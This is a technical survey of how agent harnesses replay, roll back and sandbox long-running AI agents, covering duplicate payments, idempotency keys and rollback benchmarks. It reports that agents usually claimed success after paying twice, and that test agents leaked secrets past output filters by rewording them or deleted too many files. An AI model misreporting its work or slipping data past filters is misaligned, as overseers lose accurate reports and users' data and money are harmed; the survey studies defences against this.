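*Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists the conditions for an exact replay. The starting state, code and settings must be unchanged, and the harness's logic must be deterministic. The log must contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. Replay must also compare each request with the recorded one before returning the stored result, or the agent could receive the result of a different request. If a team updates its harness while an agent is paused, the new code may not match the log.

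### A payment sent twice after a restore

Many agent products load a checkpoint and let the model continue from there instead of replaying the log to its end, so the next actions depend on what the model writes this time. *ACRFence* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number, and the bank makes the transfer. The agent then asks another service to confirm the receipt, gets a malformed reply and crashes. The harness automatically restores a checkpoint from just before the transfer.

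The restored agent has no memory of paying Bob, so it generates a new reference number and sends the transfer again. The bank catches repeats by comparing reference numbers, so it accepts the second transfer. Bob receives $1,000, and both payments look legitimate in the bank's records.

*ACRFence* tested this using a simulated bank and Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. This comparison is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicate payments. We can infer little from it about how often this happens in practice, because the test used one model and always placed the checkpoint just before the irreversible step.

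Ordinary programs can make the same mistake if they draw a new random number on each replay. AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, a guide to Amazon's durable execution tools, tells programmers to generate the number in its own recorded step, so that a replay reuses it. A language model makes the problem harder because it may also change the rest of the request, for example by sending two payments of $250.

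*ACRFence* also surveyed 12 frameworks for building agents and found reports of related problems in all of them. None guaranteed that each tool call would take effect exactly once. In LangGraph, tools ran again when an agent resumed. CrewAI users reported emails going out twice, and n8n users reported repeated charges. The survey combines different kinds of faults, though. The Cursor entry concerns an undo function that reverted the work of unrelated agents, and some other entries don't involve a restore. The number of reports also depends on how many people use each framework.

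The paper proposes a "replay-or-fork" rule. A separate log would record every irreversible tool call, and after a restore a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If a new payment differed from a logged one only in incidental details, such as the reference number or the time, the system would return the recorded answer without contacting the bank. If the recipient or amount differed, the system would block the call, show the earlier one and require the agent to explicitly start a new branch.

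The paper does not include an implementation, so nobody has yet shown how well the rule works. The second model could misjudge a call. For instance, if the user owed Bob two separate payments of $500, the model would have to tell the second payment from a repeat of the first.

People can also deliberately misuse a restore, because it may bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. The service that accepts approvals therefore needs its own record of which ones have been used.

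### Lost acknowledgments and idempotency keys

Duplicates can also happen without a restore. Suppose the bank makes a transfer, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived. Engineers call this a lost acknowledgment. The session log then records the intended transfer but no result.

In the earlier three-day example, about 130 of the 12,960 tool calls used a credential for an outside service. If each of those calls had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its acknowledgment, the chance of at least one loss during the run would be

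1 − 0.999^130 ≈ 0.12, or about 12%.

Durable execution has the same gap. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a machine that finishes a step but crashes just before reporting it. The history has no record that the step finished, so Temporal runs it again.

AWS lets the programmer choose between two risks. By default, its system reruns an interrupted step, which could pay Bob twice. In the "at most once" mode, the system stores a start record before it runs the step, and it doesn't rerun a step that began but never reported a result. The programmer also has to turn off automatic retries. Bob may then receive nothing if the system crashed after storing the start record but before sending the request.

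Avoiding both outcomes usually requires help from the bank. An idempotency key is a unique identifier that the caller sends with a request. If the key is new, the service stores it and makes the payment. If the service has seen the key before, it does not pay again. When a service supports these keys, the caller can safely resend the request with the same key until it gets an answer.

The key has to stay the same across retries. Temporal suggests making it from the run and step identifiers. This works for a program with fixed steps, but a restored agent may take a different path. If the transfer was call 5,580 and the restored agent makes one extra call first, the transfer becomes call 5,581 and gets a new key.

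A harness could instead calculate the key from the contents of the request. Two identical requests would then share a key, even if a customer wanted two identical gift cards. A small change in a payment's description would also give the same payment a new key. A safer method is to give each intended action its own key and store the keys where a restore cannot overwrite them.

Teams that control the database often don't need idempotency keys. AWS recommends conditional writes, such as inserting a row only if no row with the same identifier exists. Teams can also make an update safe to repeat by having it set the final value, for example setting a balance to €900 instead of subtracting €100.

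### UndoBench: success without faults and recovery from them

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover from lost acknowledgments. Its main test used 12 simulated workflows, including a subscription renewal, a software release and an urgent message to an engineer. Each trial paired a normal run with a second run from the same random seed, in which the service made the requested change but the agent received an error. Comparing the two runs shows whether an agent failed because it could not do the task or because it could not recover from the error.

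Across 2,880 paired trials, the agents succeeded in 83.5% of the fault-free runs. They recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the 2,406 trials where the fault-free run succeeded. Naive retry, one of the three recovery methods, resends a failed call up to three times. It produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of its trials.

The main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, were small. Sah and colleagues later repeated the test with two commercial models, which recovered even less often.

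| Models | Success without faults | Recovery with naive retry | Recovery with idempotency keys | Trials with duplicates, naive retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 33.3% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

Keys helped only modestly because just three of the 12 workflows used a service that supported them. In the main test, the agents recovered in every eligible trial of those three workflows. With so few workflows, the overall gain was not statistically significant.

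Sah and colleagues then added support for keys to every service and tested the commercial models again. Recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates in 960 trials. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened before the agent made a tool call. The models had not changed, so most of the earlier failures came from services that could not detect repeated requests.

Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. Sah and colleagues compared faults before, during and after a change in four multi-step workflows. The table shows how often the commercial models recovered, again counting only trials where the normal run succeeded.

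| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Idempotency keys, where supported | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Checking before retrying | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Retrying works well when nothing has happened yet, but a half-finished change is harder to resume because some steps may need repeating and others may not. In a cloud deployment, a check showed that the new service already existed, so the agent could move on to switching the traffic over. In a Git workflow, the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked the next command, so the agent needed a way to repair the repository as well as information about its state.

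### Checking what happened before retrying

After a timeout, an agent can ask the service whether the action took effect and resend the request only if it did not. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a wrapper around tool calls that does this and also attaches idempotency keys. In one simulated task, a Gemini Flash-Lite agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper reduced duplicates from 72% of runs to 20%, with 25 runs per method.

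The check has to cover details, because checking only that an invoice exists would miss a partial failure that left out the amount. In a separate test, Mansoor and colleagues found that an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that did both, because each retry was another chance for something to go wrong.

*UndoBench* makes this kind of caution look better than it is. In its lost-acknowledgment test, the first request had always succeeded, so not retrying was correct every time. In seven of the 12 workflows, the check was inconclusive and the agent passed by not retrying. In real use, some of those requests would never arrive, and the agent would leave the work undone.

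The best recent models usually check whether an action has already happened before repeating it, even without a special wrapper. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs, most of which included an instruction to perform each action exactly once. The six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs where a timeout followed a completed request. When Li added automatic retries that ran before the model saw the error, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Much of the duplication in *UndoBench* may therefore come from its naive-retry rule, which leaves little room for the model's judgement.

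The same six models did much worse when the original request was merely late, duplicating the action in 56% of those runs. Suppose an agent requests a payment at 12:00 and gets a timeout. At 12:01 it checks, finds no payment and sends the request again. The first request then goes through at 12:02, and the customer pays twice.

Li proved that checking whether a request took effect cannot by itself prevent a repeated action unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Until a delayed request takes effect, the agent cannot tell it from one that never arrived. An agent that always completes the task when a request is lost must resend the request within some time T. If the original takes longer than T to take effect and appear in the service's records, the agent will resend it too, and the action will happen twice.

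Waiting helps if the delay is short and known. When late requests always arrived after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every service supported idempotency keys, agents got 92% of runs right in under a minute.

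Across all the faults Li tested for this comparison, offering keys everywhere cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key out of its first attempt or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The harness should therefore assign the keys. Li's agents also still had their first attempt in context, unlike the restored agent that paid Bob twice.

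A check that can miss a late request may be worse than no check. The strongest models duplicated 13% of actions at services that offered no way to look up the result, compared with 28% at services that always showed current data. Without a lookup, the models usually asked a human operator, who in Li's simulation knew whether the action had gone through. A real operator might have to phone the bank to find out.

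The agents rarely revealed their mistakes. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so someone reading only the final report would have had no reason to look for a second payment.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues handle this uncertainty more formally in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026). Their system lists every state that the outside services could be in, given what the agent has observed. After a timeout, a payment may be complete, lost or still on its way. If a lookup finds no payment, it may still be either lost or on its way, so the system blocks a second request unless a valid key makes it harmless. Meanwhile, the agent can wait, work on another part of the task or hand the problem to a person. The system certifies the task as complete only if it is complete in every state still on the list.

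Zhu and colleagues tested two small local models under these restrictions. The models reached a certified completion in 30 of 58 cases when a planning program recommended the next action, but in only 9 when they had the same evidence without a recommendation.

The planning may not be necessary. In a separate test without language models, a set of simple rules and the planner each completed 28 of 37 cases. The rules took 0.14 seconds of computing in total to choose the actions, and the planner took 9.5 seconds. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether advice from the simple rules would help the models as much as the planner's advice.

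Both tests gave the system a complete list of the ways each service might behave, including possible delays. Real services rarely publish that much detail. An agent that resumes work with an unfamiliar service will often have to leave a payment unresolved and ask someone.

### What to recheck after a long pause

Replay returns old results by design. This is right for a payment, which should happen only once, but may be wrong for information the agent has read. Suppose an agent reads a price list on Friday and pauses, and a colleague changes the prices on Saturday. On Monday, replay gives the agent Friday's list, and the agent sends invoices with the wrong amounts. The harness should keep the record of what the agent did, but have the agent reread anything its next steps depend on.

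Even a fresh reading can go out of date before the agent acts on it. A conditional write closes this gap for databases. If each price has a version number and the agent read version 17, it can send

`UPDATE prices SET amount = 1250, version = 18 WHERE id = 42 AND version = 17`

If a colleague has changed the price in the meantime, the version no longer matches and the command changes nothing. The agent then has to read the new price and reconsider. Just before the agent writes to a file, the harness can compare the file's current hash with the one in the log.

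The model may have changed as well. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, warns that hosted models change over time, so running the same prompt a month later is a new experiment. A resumed agent may interpret its old notes differently, which is another reason to write down restrictions explicitly.

Expired credentials are usually easy to notice because the service rejects the next request, and the harness can then request a new token. An expired idempotency key is more dangerous. If a service stores keys for 24 hours, it will treat Monday's retry of a Friday payment as a new one. In the cases that Zhu and colleagues built around expired keys, the models completed none of four with the evidence alone and all four with the planner's advice. After a long pause, the harness should look for the original payment before resending anything, even if it still has the key.

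An approval saved in a checkpoint may also no longer be valid when the agent resumes. If a manager approves a deletion on Friday and withdraws the approval on Saturday, a checkpoint from Friday still contains the approval. The harness should therefore check the approval system again immediately before the deletion.

That check comes too late if the agent sent the request before it paused and the request is still in a queue. Zhu and colleagues distinguish services that check permission when they accept a request from those that check when they carry it out. In one of their simulated cases, the service did not check again before carrying out the request, and the action took effect after the permission had expired. The harness could not have prevented this by itself, so someone would have had to cancel the request at the service.

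## Rolling back to an earlier state

A resumed agent continues from where it stopped, but sometimes it would do better to discard its recent work. For example, an agent that has overwritten its source files can't easily repair them by continuing, because it no longer has the originals. It needs to return to a checkpoint from before the mistake without losing good work that came later.

### How AgentRewind goes back

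AgentRewind saves a checkpoint before each model response. The checkpoint pairs the messages in the model's context with the files in its working folder. AgentRewind stores the file versions in its own Git repository outside that folder, so they don't mix with the project's history.

The agent gets two extra tools. One lists up to 80 checkpoints, with a summary of the tool calls and file changes that followed each. With the other, the agent chooses a checkpoint and writes a note to carry back, perhaps about a hypothesis that proved false or an approach worth trying instead. The rewind then has four steps:

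1. The program that launched the agent saves the choice and the note to disk, ends the current process and starts a new one.
2. AgentRewind reverts changed files, brings back deleted ones and removes new ones.
3. It rebuilds the conversation up to the checkpoint from its log.
4. It adds the notes from this and all earlier rewinds to the context, and the model continues from there.

The agent may still repeat emails or payments that it sent after the checkpoint, unless the note mentions them.

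AgentRewind also leaves running processes alone. If the workspace is a Git repository, as most coding projects are, *AgentRewind* warns that a rewind restores the files but not the repository's history. Rewinding would therefore not recover a branch the agent had deleted.

### The MettleBench experiment

AgentRewind's developers tested it on MettleBench, their set of 82 engineering assignments adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each assignment has 5 to 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order whenever the agent submits its work. The agent learns only about the first requirement that fails. A run ends when every requirement passes or when the same one fails in five submissions in a row.

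The order of work often matters. In one assignment, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a Git history and recover colleagues' commits that no branch points to. Removing the passwords involves purging unreachable commits, so an agent that removes the passwords first destroys the colleagues' work. Every assignment can be solved without a rollback if the agent does the steps in the right order.

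The developers compared AgentRewind with three other strategies. In the first, the agent continued from its current state after a failed submission. In the second, it restarted from the beginning with a record of earlier failures. In the third, called "safety review", it continued as usual, but a small second model blocked any action it judged unsafe. The table shows the share of assignments completed, averaged over three runs.

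| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with a record of failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind's lead over restarting was not statistically significant. The safety review result is weak evidence about reviewing actions in general, because MettleBench measures finished work, not harm avoided. The reviewing model was also small, and the system counted any reply it couldn't parse as a block.

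In one assignment, rewinding worked better than either continuing or restarting. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomy files and then catalogue some images, including six deliberately broken ones that had to stay unchanged. When it simply continued, it ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones, and it could not recreate the originals. Restarting brought back the originals but discarded the finished repair, and none of 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent chose the same wrong setting, but it went back to just before it ran the program and finished with the repair intact.

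Partial rollbacks were much less useful. When AgentRewind restored the context but left the files as they were, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the assignments, compared with 62.2% when it simply continued. Restoring both the context and the files without a note gave 51.2%. Restoring the files but keeping the full conversation gave 65.9%.

The developers also took 50 runs that had failed under the continue strategy and retried each from the same state. Continuing succeeded in 4 of them and AgentRewind in 15, so most still failed with either strategy.

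MettleBench probably overstates the benefit for ordinary tasks, because its own tasks depend heavily on operations that the usual tools can't reverse. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate was 83.1% with AgentRewind, 78.7% with continuing (four fewer tasks) and 70.8% with restarting.

*AgentRewind* does not report token use or monetary cost for the four strategies. The experiment set no limit on steps, tokens or rewinds, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. But agents using the continue strategy stopped improving early, which suggests that more steps alone would not have closed the gap. The runs were also short. GPT-5.4 averaged about 50 model and tool calls per assignment with the continue strategy, while the three-day run in the earlier example makes 12,960 tool calls.

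### Training agents to rewind

GPT-5.4 had no special training in when to go back. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to decide when to go back, using a method called ReTRAIL. They used Minesweeper, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, simulated household tasks and simulated science experiments. The table shows average success rates across the four.

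| Training | No rewinding | Rewinding allowed | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 66.3% | 64.7% | 72.3% |
| Learning across repeated attempts (LaMer) | 67.7% | 68.0% | 77.5% |
| ReTRAIL | 71.2% | 76.8% | 89.7% |

Models that had not learned to rewind gained almost nothing from being able to do so, and some did slightly worse. ReTRAIL's gain from rewinding within one attempt was 1.3 percentage points on short tasks and 7.8 on long ones.

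ReTRAIL rewards the model for writing useful notes. The reward is

progress after returning − progress on the abandoned attempt.

If the abandoned attempt at a household task met one of four goals and the new one met three, the note would score 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Notes helped a lot when the model had several attempts. In Minesweeper, the success rate over three attempts was 95.3% with notes and 69.7% when the model received the raw record of the abandoned attempt instead.

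The training gives less direct feedback on when to go back and how far. The score for the rewind decision doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, so good and poor choices of checkpoint can get the same score. Ye and colleagues suggest fixing this in future work.

The right-hand column also depends on undoing failures that would be permanent in real work. A Minesweeper agent that hits a mine can roll back knowing where the mine is, but an agent that deletes a customer's only database usually can't undo the deletion.

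GPT-5.4 gained 25.6 points on MettleBench without training, while the untrained Qwen model gained nothing. GPT-5.4 is far more capable, but a failed submission also showed it that something was wrong. A Sokoban player who has pushed a box into a corner gets no such message and has to notice the problem unaided.

### Who should trigger a rollback

An agent can roll back only after it notices a mistake. *AgentRewind* acknowledges that its system relies on outside checks to detect a stalled run. After each failed submission, the feedback also prompts the agent to choose between repairing its work and rolling back. A database migration rarely comes with such checks, and one that rounds prices incorrectly produces no error message.

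An automatic test can trigger a rollback. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* shows how a program built on the company's developer kit can restore files when a condition is met, such as a failed validation. Restoring the files doesn't rewind the conversation, so the program should also tell the agent that its files have changed.

Tests work at 3 am, but they sometimes fail for unrelated reasons, such as a slow network. Suppose a test does this once in 200 runs, and the harness runs it every 20 minutes for three days, or 216 times. The chance of at least one unnecessary rollback is

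1 − 0.995^216 ≈ 0.66, or about 66%.

If the harness repeated each failed test and rolled back only after a second failure, the chance would drop to about 0.5%, assuming the failures are independent. A network outage could cause both failures, so the harness should also save the current state before it restores an old one.

A person takes longer than an automated test to decide whether to roll back, but can know things that no test covers, such as whether a colleague has been editing the same file. An agent can reasonably rewind on its own inside a sandbox that nobody else uses. When the data is shared, a failed test should freeze the agent, and a person should decide whether to roll back.

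The agent's note may be wrong, whoever triggers the rollback. Suppose a test fails because an old server is still running, and the agent concludes that its correct rounding fix doesn't work. It writes this in the note and rewinds. The restored agent then avoids the right fix, and it no longer has in its context the evidence it could have used to correct the note. AgentRewind would also include the note after every later rewind.

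Notes helped on average, but *AgentRewind* does not report how often they were wrong. The restart strategy in the same experiment used a safer record, which a program compiled from the test results. A harness could attach such a record to the agent's note, along with the file changes from the abandoned attempt. The agent could then check its earlier explanation against what happened.

### What product rewind features restore

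In most current products, a person starts the rewind, and the features differ mainly in what they restore.

| Feature | Restores | Does not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `/rewind` | Edits by its file-editing tools, the conversation, or both | Changes by shell commands, most subagents' edits, linked files, most edits from outside the session |
| Gemini CLI, `/rewind` | Edits by its file-editing tools, the conversation, or both | Changes by shell commands, manual edits |
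| Gemini CLI, `/restore` | All project files and the conversation | Anything outside the project |
| Cursor, checkpoints | The agent's file changes | Manual edits |
| Replit, rollback | Files, the agent's memory, the development database | The production database |
| Google ADK, rewind | The session's stored data and files | Data shared between sessions or users, outside systems |

Restoring only the conversation calls for caution because it leaves the model with files it doesn't remember changing. That combination did worst in AgentRewind's tests. Google's *Rewind*, the guide to the command in its Gemini coding agent, notes that users who restore only the files may have to tell the model about the reverted files. Gemini's command can also go back past a point where the harness compressed the conversation, because it rebuilds the history from stored session data. This could recover an instruction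 that a summary had dropped.

Gemini's `/restore` command covers more files. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, the agent copies the whole project into a separate Git repository before one of its tools modifies a file. Users could therefore use an earlier copy to restore files that a shell script deleted later. However, they have to switch the feature on, and the copies are in their home directory, so a command like the one that deleted most of the files on a user's Mac would delete the copies too.

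Cursor also keeps its checkpoints on the user's machine and recommends Git for permanent history. Its cloud agents, which are well suited to long unattended runs, have no restore button. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, this is deliberate because the changes happen on a remote machine.

Like Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot command-line agent saves only one checkpoint per prompt, according to GitHub, and so does Cursor, according to a reply in another forum thread, *Cursor 3*. That is too few for a multi-day run.

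According to Replit's *data recovery*, a rollback does not affect the production database, which has its own recovery tool. That page lists the development database among the things a rollback restores, but Replit's *checkpoints and rollbacks* describes restoring it as optional. Users should check the confirmation dialog before relying on either description.

After a rewind, Google's toolkit for building agents, ADK, leaves the undone requests out of later model calls but keeps them in the log, so an investigator can still see what happened. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* warns against rewinding an active session because ADK updates the stored data, the files and the log separately, which could leave them inconsistent.

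### Work done after the checkpoint

Suppose an agent edits a product catalogue at 10 am, and a colleague corrects some prices in the same file at noon. At 2 pm someone notices that the agent's edit was wrong and restores the version from before 10 am. This removes the agent's mistake, but it also erases the colleague's corrections without showing an error message.

On a multi-day run, the agent may have done much of the later work itself. If someone discovers at hour 70 a mistake made at hour 10, a full rollback discards 60 hours of work, or 10,800 tool calls in the earlier example. Much of that work may be unrelated to the mistake.

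In *Can You Undo It?*, a paper on classifying agent actions by reversibility, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. The simplest restores the whole saved file. A more careful method does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.

A three-way merge is more selective. It compares the version of the file from before the agent's edit, the version from just after it, and the current version. The first two show what the agent changed, and the last two show what anyone changed later. The merge removes the agent's changes and keeps the later ones, unless they overlap.

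| Later change | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A different paragraph | Erases the later change | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| The same line | Erases the later change | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

All four test files gave the same results. When a method does not change the file, the agent's mistake remains, and a person has to decide what to do.

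Even a successful merge can break the code, because merging only compares text. If the agent renamed a function and a colleague then used the new name elsewhere, undoing the rename would leave the colleague's code calling a function that no longer exists. The harness should run the project's tests after a merge.

Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems with Git. In one test, an agent made a commit and a colleague then added another. The standard command for going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, but the branch no longer included it. A check that blocked the undo unless the agent's commit was still the newest prevented this.

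A second test undid a commit that had completed a merge of two branches. This restored the files correctly, but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. If someone committed those files again, Git would create an ordinary commit with no link to the second branch.

In a SQLite database, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table along with that row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a recovery test that only compares the restored data with the original would count the undo as a success.

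Changes to existing rows are easier to undo selectively if the harness has saved the old values. If an agent wrongly changed a price from 1,999 to 2,000 cents, the harness can reverse the change with a conditional write:

`UPDATE prices SET amount = 1999 WHERE id = 42 AND amount = 2000`

In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this kind of update restored the agent's row, preserved later changes to other rows, and left the row alone if someone had changed it again. It would wrongly overwrite the price if the colleague had checked it and confirmed 2,000, because the value would be the same. Checking a version number instead, as in the earlier price example, would reveal the difference.

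These experiments used small artificial files and databases, and each change finished before the next began. They show that an undo can destroy later work, but not how often that happens. They also didn't test a colleague saving a file between the check and the restore. Locking the file, or doing both steps in a single database transaction, would prevent such a save.

When a lot of work has been done since the checkpoint, it is usually safer to restore the checkpoint into a separate copy, compare it with the current data and move over only what is needed. Anyone who replaces the live version should save it first so that they can reverse the rollback. Replit lets users reverse a rollback by rolling forward to a later checkpoint.

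Selective undo also misses whatever the agent derived from the bad data. If the agent calculated 300 invoices from a wrong price, correcting the price does not correct the invoices. The session log can help find them, and the harness can recalculate any that are still in the database, but restoring a file or a row does not change the invoices that customers have already received.

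## Holding back changes and undoing those that have taken effect

Wrong invoices are easier to correct if someone checks them before they go out. Several research groups have therefore built sandboxes that treat an agent's work like a database transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. Some changes can't wait for a check, so the harness needs to have a compensating action ready for them.

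### Working on a private copy

In a transactional sandbox, the agent edits a private copy of the project while everyone else still sees the original. When the agent finishes a piece of work, a test program or a person checks it. If the work passes, the sandbox commits it by moving all the changes into the original together. Otherwise, the sandbox discards the copy, and the project loses only the time the agent spent.

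Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, describes a simple, related design. The sandbox runs read-only commands such as `ls` directly and refuses commands on a blocklist, such as `rm -rf /`. For any other command, it copies the project folder, runs the command and reads the exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. If the command fails, the sandbox restores the saved copy; otherwise, it deletes the copy. Other programs can see half-finished changes because the agent works on the original folder rather than the copy.

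Yan tested harmless, forbidden, failing and successful commands, with 20 attempts each, and the sandbox handled all 80 correctly. Copying a 250 MB project raised the average time to install a package from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. That is a 39% increase, although Yan reports 14.5%. At the same speed, copying a 25 GB project would add about three minutes to each such command.

The exit code is a weak check. A cleanup script that empties the wrong folder still finishes normally, so the sandbox would keep the emptied folder and delete the only clean copy.

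*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a file system that gives the agent a branch that starts out empty and copies a file into it only when the agent first changes that file. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the project had 100 files or 10,000. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB. An agent can try several fixes in parallel branches. Once the first branch commits, BranchFS invalidates the others because they started from a version that is now out of date.

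BranchFS makes the original read-only while branches exist. This prevents conflicts, but if an agent kept a branch open for three days, its colleagues couldn't edit the project until it finished. Some links also lead out of the branch to the real files, much like the junctions through which Craig's agent reached 48,218 live files. BranchFS isolates only files. Wang and Zheng have designed a Linux system call that would also isolate running processes, but they haven't built it.

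### Cordon and its outbox

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that also holds back external effects. The sandbox applies the agent's file changes to a shadow version that only the agent sees. It puts messages and other requests to outside services in an outbox, which stores their recipients and contents until the commit.

Cordon also records which earlier results each action depends on. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret API key, summarises the log and posts the summary in the team's chat. Each step looks reasonable on its own. A filter that scans the message for the key may miss it if the agent has encoded or reworded the key. Cordon's records connect the message to the log, so its check can stop the message before anyone reads it.

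Cordon logs its intended changes before committing, so after a crash it can finish the commit or revert it. It does not resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which an agent would break a safety policy, for example by leaking a secret or deleting too many files. An unprotected agent did so in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products, such as prompt filters and output scanners, stopped 14, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon is designed to catch, so its success rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

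In one of these tasks, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the policy allowed. Cordon held back the deletions, counted them and discarded them. A limit on the number of deletions can catch a mistake even when the agent has misunderstood what it is deleting.

Cordon had little effect on the agent's success at ordinary work. On subsets of two standard benchmarks, the success rate rose from 87.5% to 90% on one and stayed at 100% on the other. Excluding the time spent waiting for approvals, Cordon's processing took up 22% to 23% of the running time on the risky tasks. Including those waits, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when every flagged action was approved. The average fell to 23.6 seconds when the actions were rejected, because rejections ended risky runs early, but harmless tasks would not save time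 this way.

Chen and colleagues also compared Cordon with Git on five failed runs, repeating each three times. After every rollback, they checked whether the work could continue.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median file differences left | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.2 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11.0 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.3 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
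| Git reset and clean | 21.7 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The last method failed in the run where the agent had changed file permissions, which Git does not fully record. Cordon rolls back quickly because it does more of the work beforehand, but the failed step, rollback and check together took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 to 111 milliseconds with Git.

These guarantees cover only the tools that Cordon controls. Cordon either blocks an unsupported plugin or records that the guarantees don't cover the plugin's effects. Cordon also copies the project folder to run a command, so large projects slow it down.

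### What it costs to wait

Holding an agent's emails until its task is finished can leave the run stuck. If the agent needs a supplier to reply with a price before it can finish, the harness has to send the question early, which commits part of the work before the harness can check all of it.

An agent expects a result from its tool call even when it doesn't need a reply. When an agent tries to send an email in *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), the harness returns a stand-in message that the email is queued. But a hotel reservation can be cancelled later, so the system books the room at once and the agent gets a real confirmation.

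Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with a workflow that prepared an email and then failed for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or outdated data. None of the 500 emails in the test should have gone out.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Compensating after the failure | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong category | 300 |

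Every method also delivered all 500 emails in a second set that should have gone out. Two older techniques matched Atomix's score of zero, but only after the developers had written special code for the email tool. The bottom row shows how much depends on labels, because Atomix holds an email back only if someone has marked emails as irreversible.

If the harness holds back several messages, it has to release them one after another at the commit, so the first will already have gone out if the second fails permanently. Atomix records which message was sent, but it can't ensure that either all of them are sent or none are unless the outside services support a joint commit, which ordinary email and web services do not.

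Some systems do not allow a private copy. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent repairing a live cluster of servers. The agent has to apply a change to the cluster and watch what happens before it can choose the next step.

Long transactions also collide with other people's work. Suppose colleagues change something the agent relies on about once every eight hours, at random times. A transaction that takes half an hour has about a 6% chance of running into such a change:

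1 − e^(−0.5/8) ≈ 0.06.

For a transaction of 72 hours, the chance is 1 − e^(−9), or more than 99.9%.

Databases can lock data so that other transactions wait, or let them all continue and redo any whose data has changed. Both methods work well when a transaction takes milliseconds. Lyu and colleagues tried both methods on ten pairs of conflicting agent tasks. With locks, the pairs finished only 1.04 times as fast as when the agents took turns, because the agents were often stuck waiting for each other and one had to start over. Redoing work was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens. With no coordination at all, only 13% of trials ended correctly.

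CoAgent lets changes take effect immediately and notifies an agent when something it has read has changed. The agent then decides which parts of its own work to repair. Pairs of agents finished 1.4 times as fast this way as when they took turns, but in five of 100 trials an agent wrongly decided that a change didn't matter.

A multi-day run should therefore commit its work in small pieces. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest one phase of work per transaction and advise against putting a whole long-running workflow in a single transaction. But each commit makes a piece of the work visible to others, and if a later piece fails, the sandbox can no longer simply discard the earlier ones.

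### Sagas

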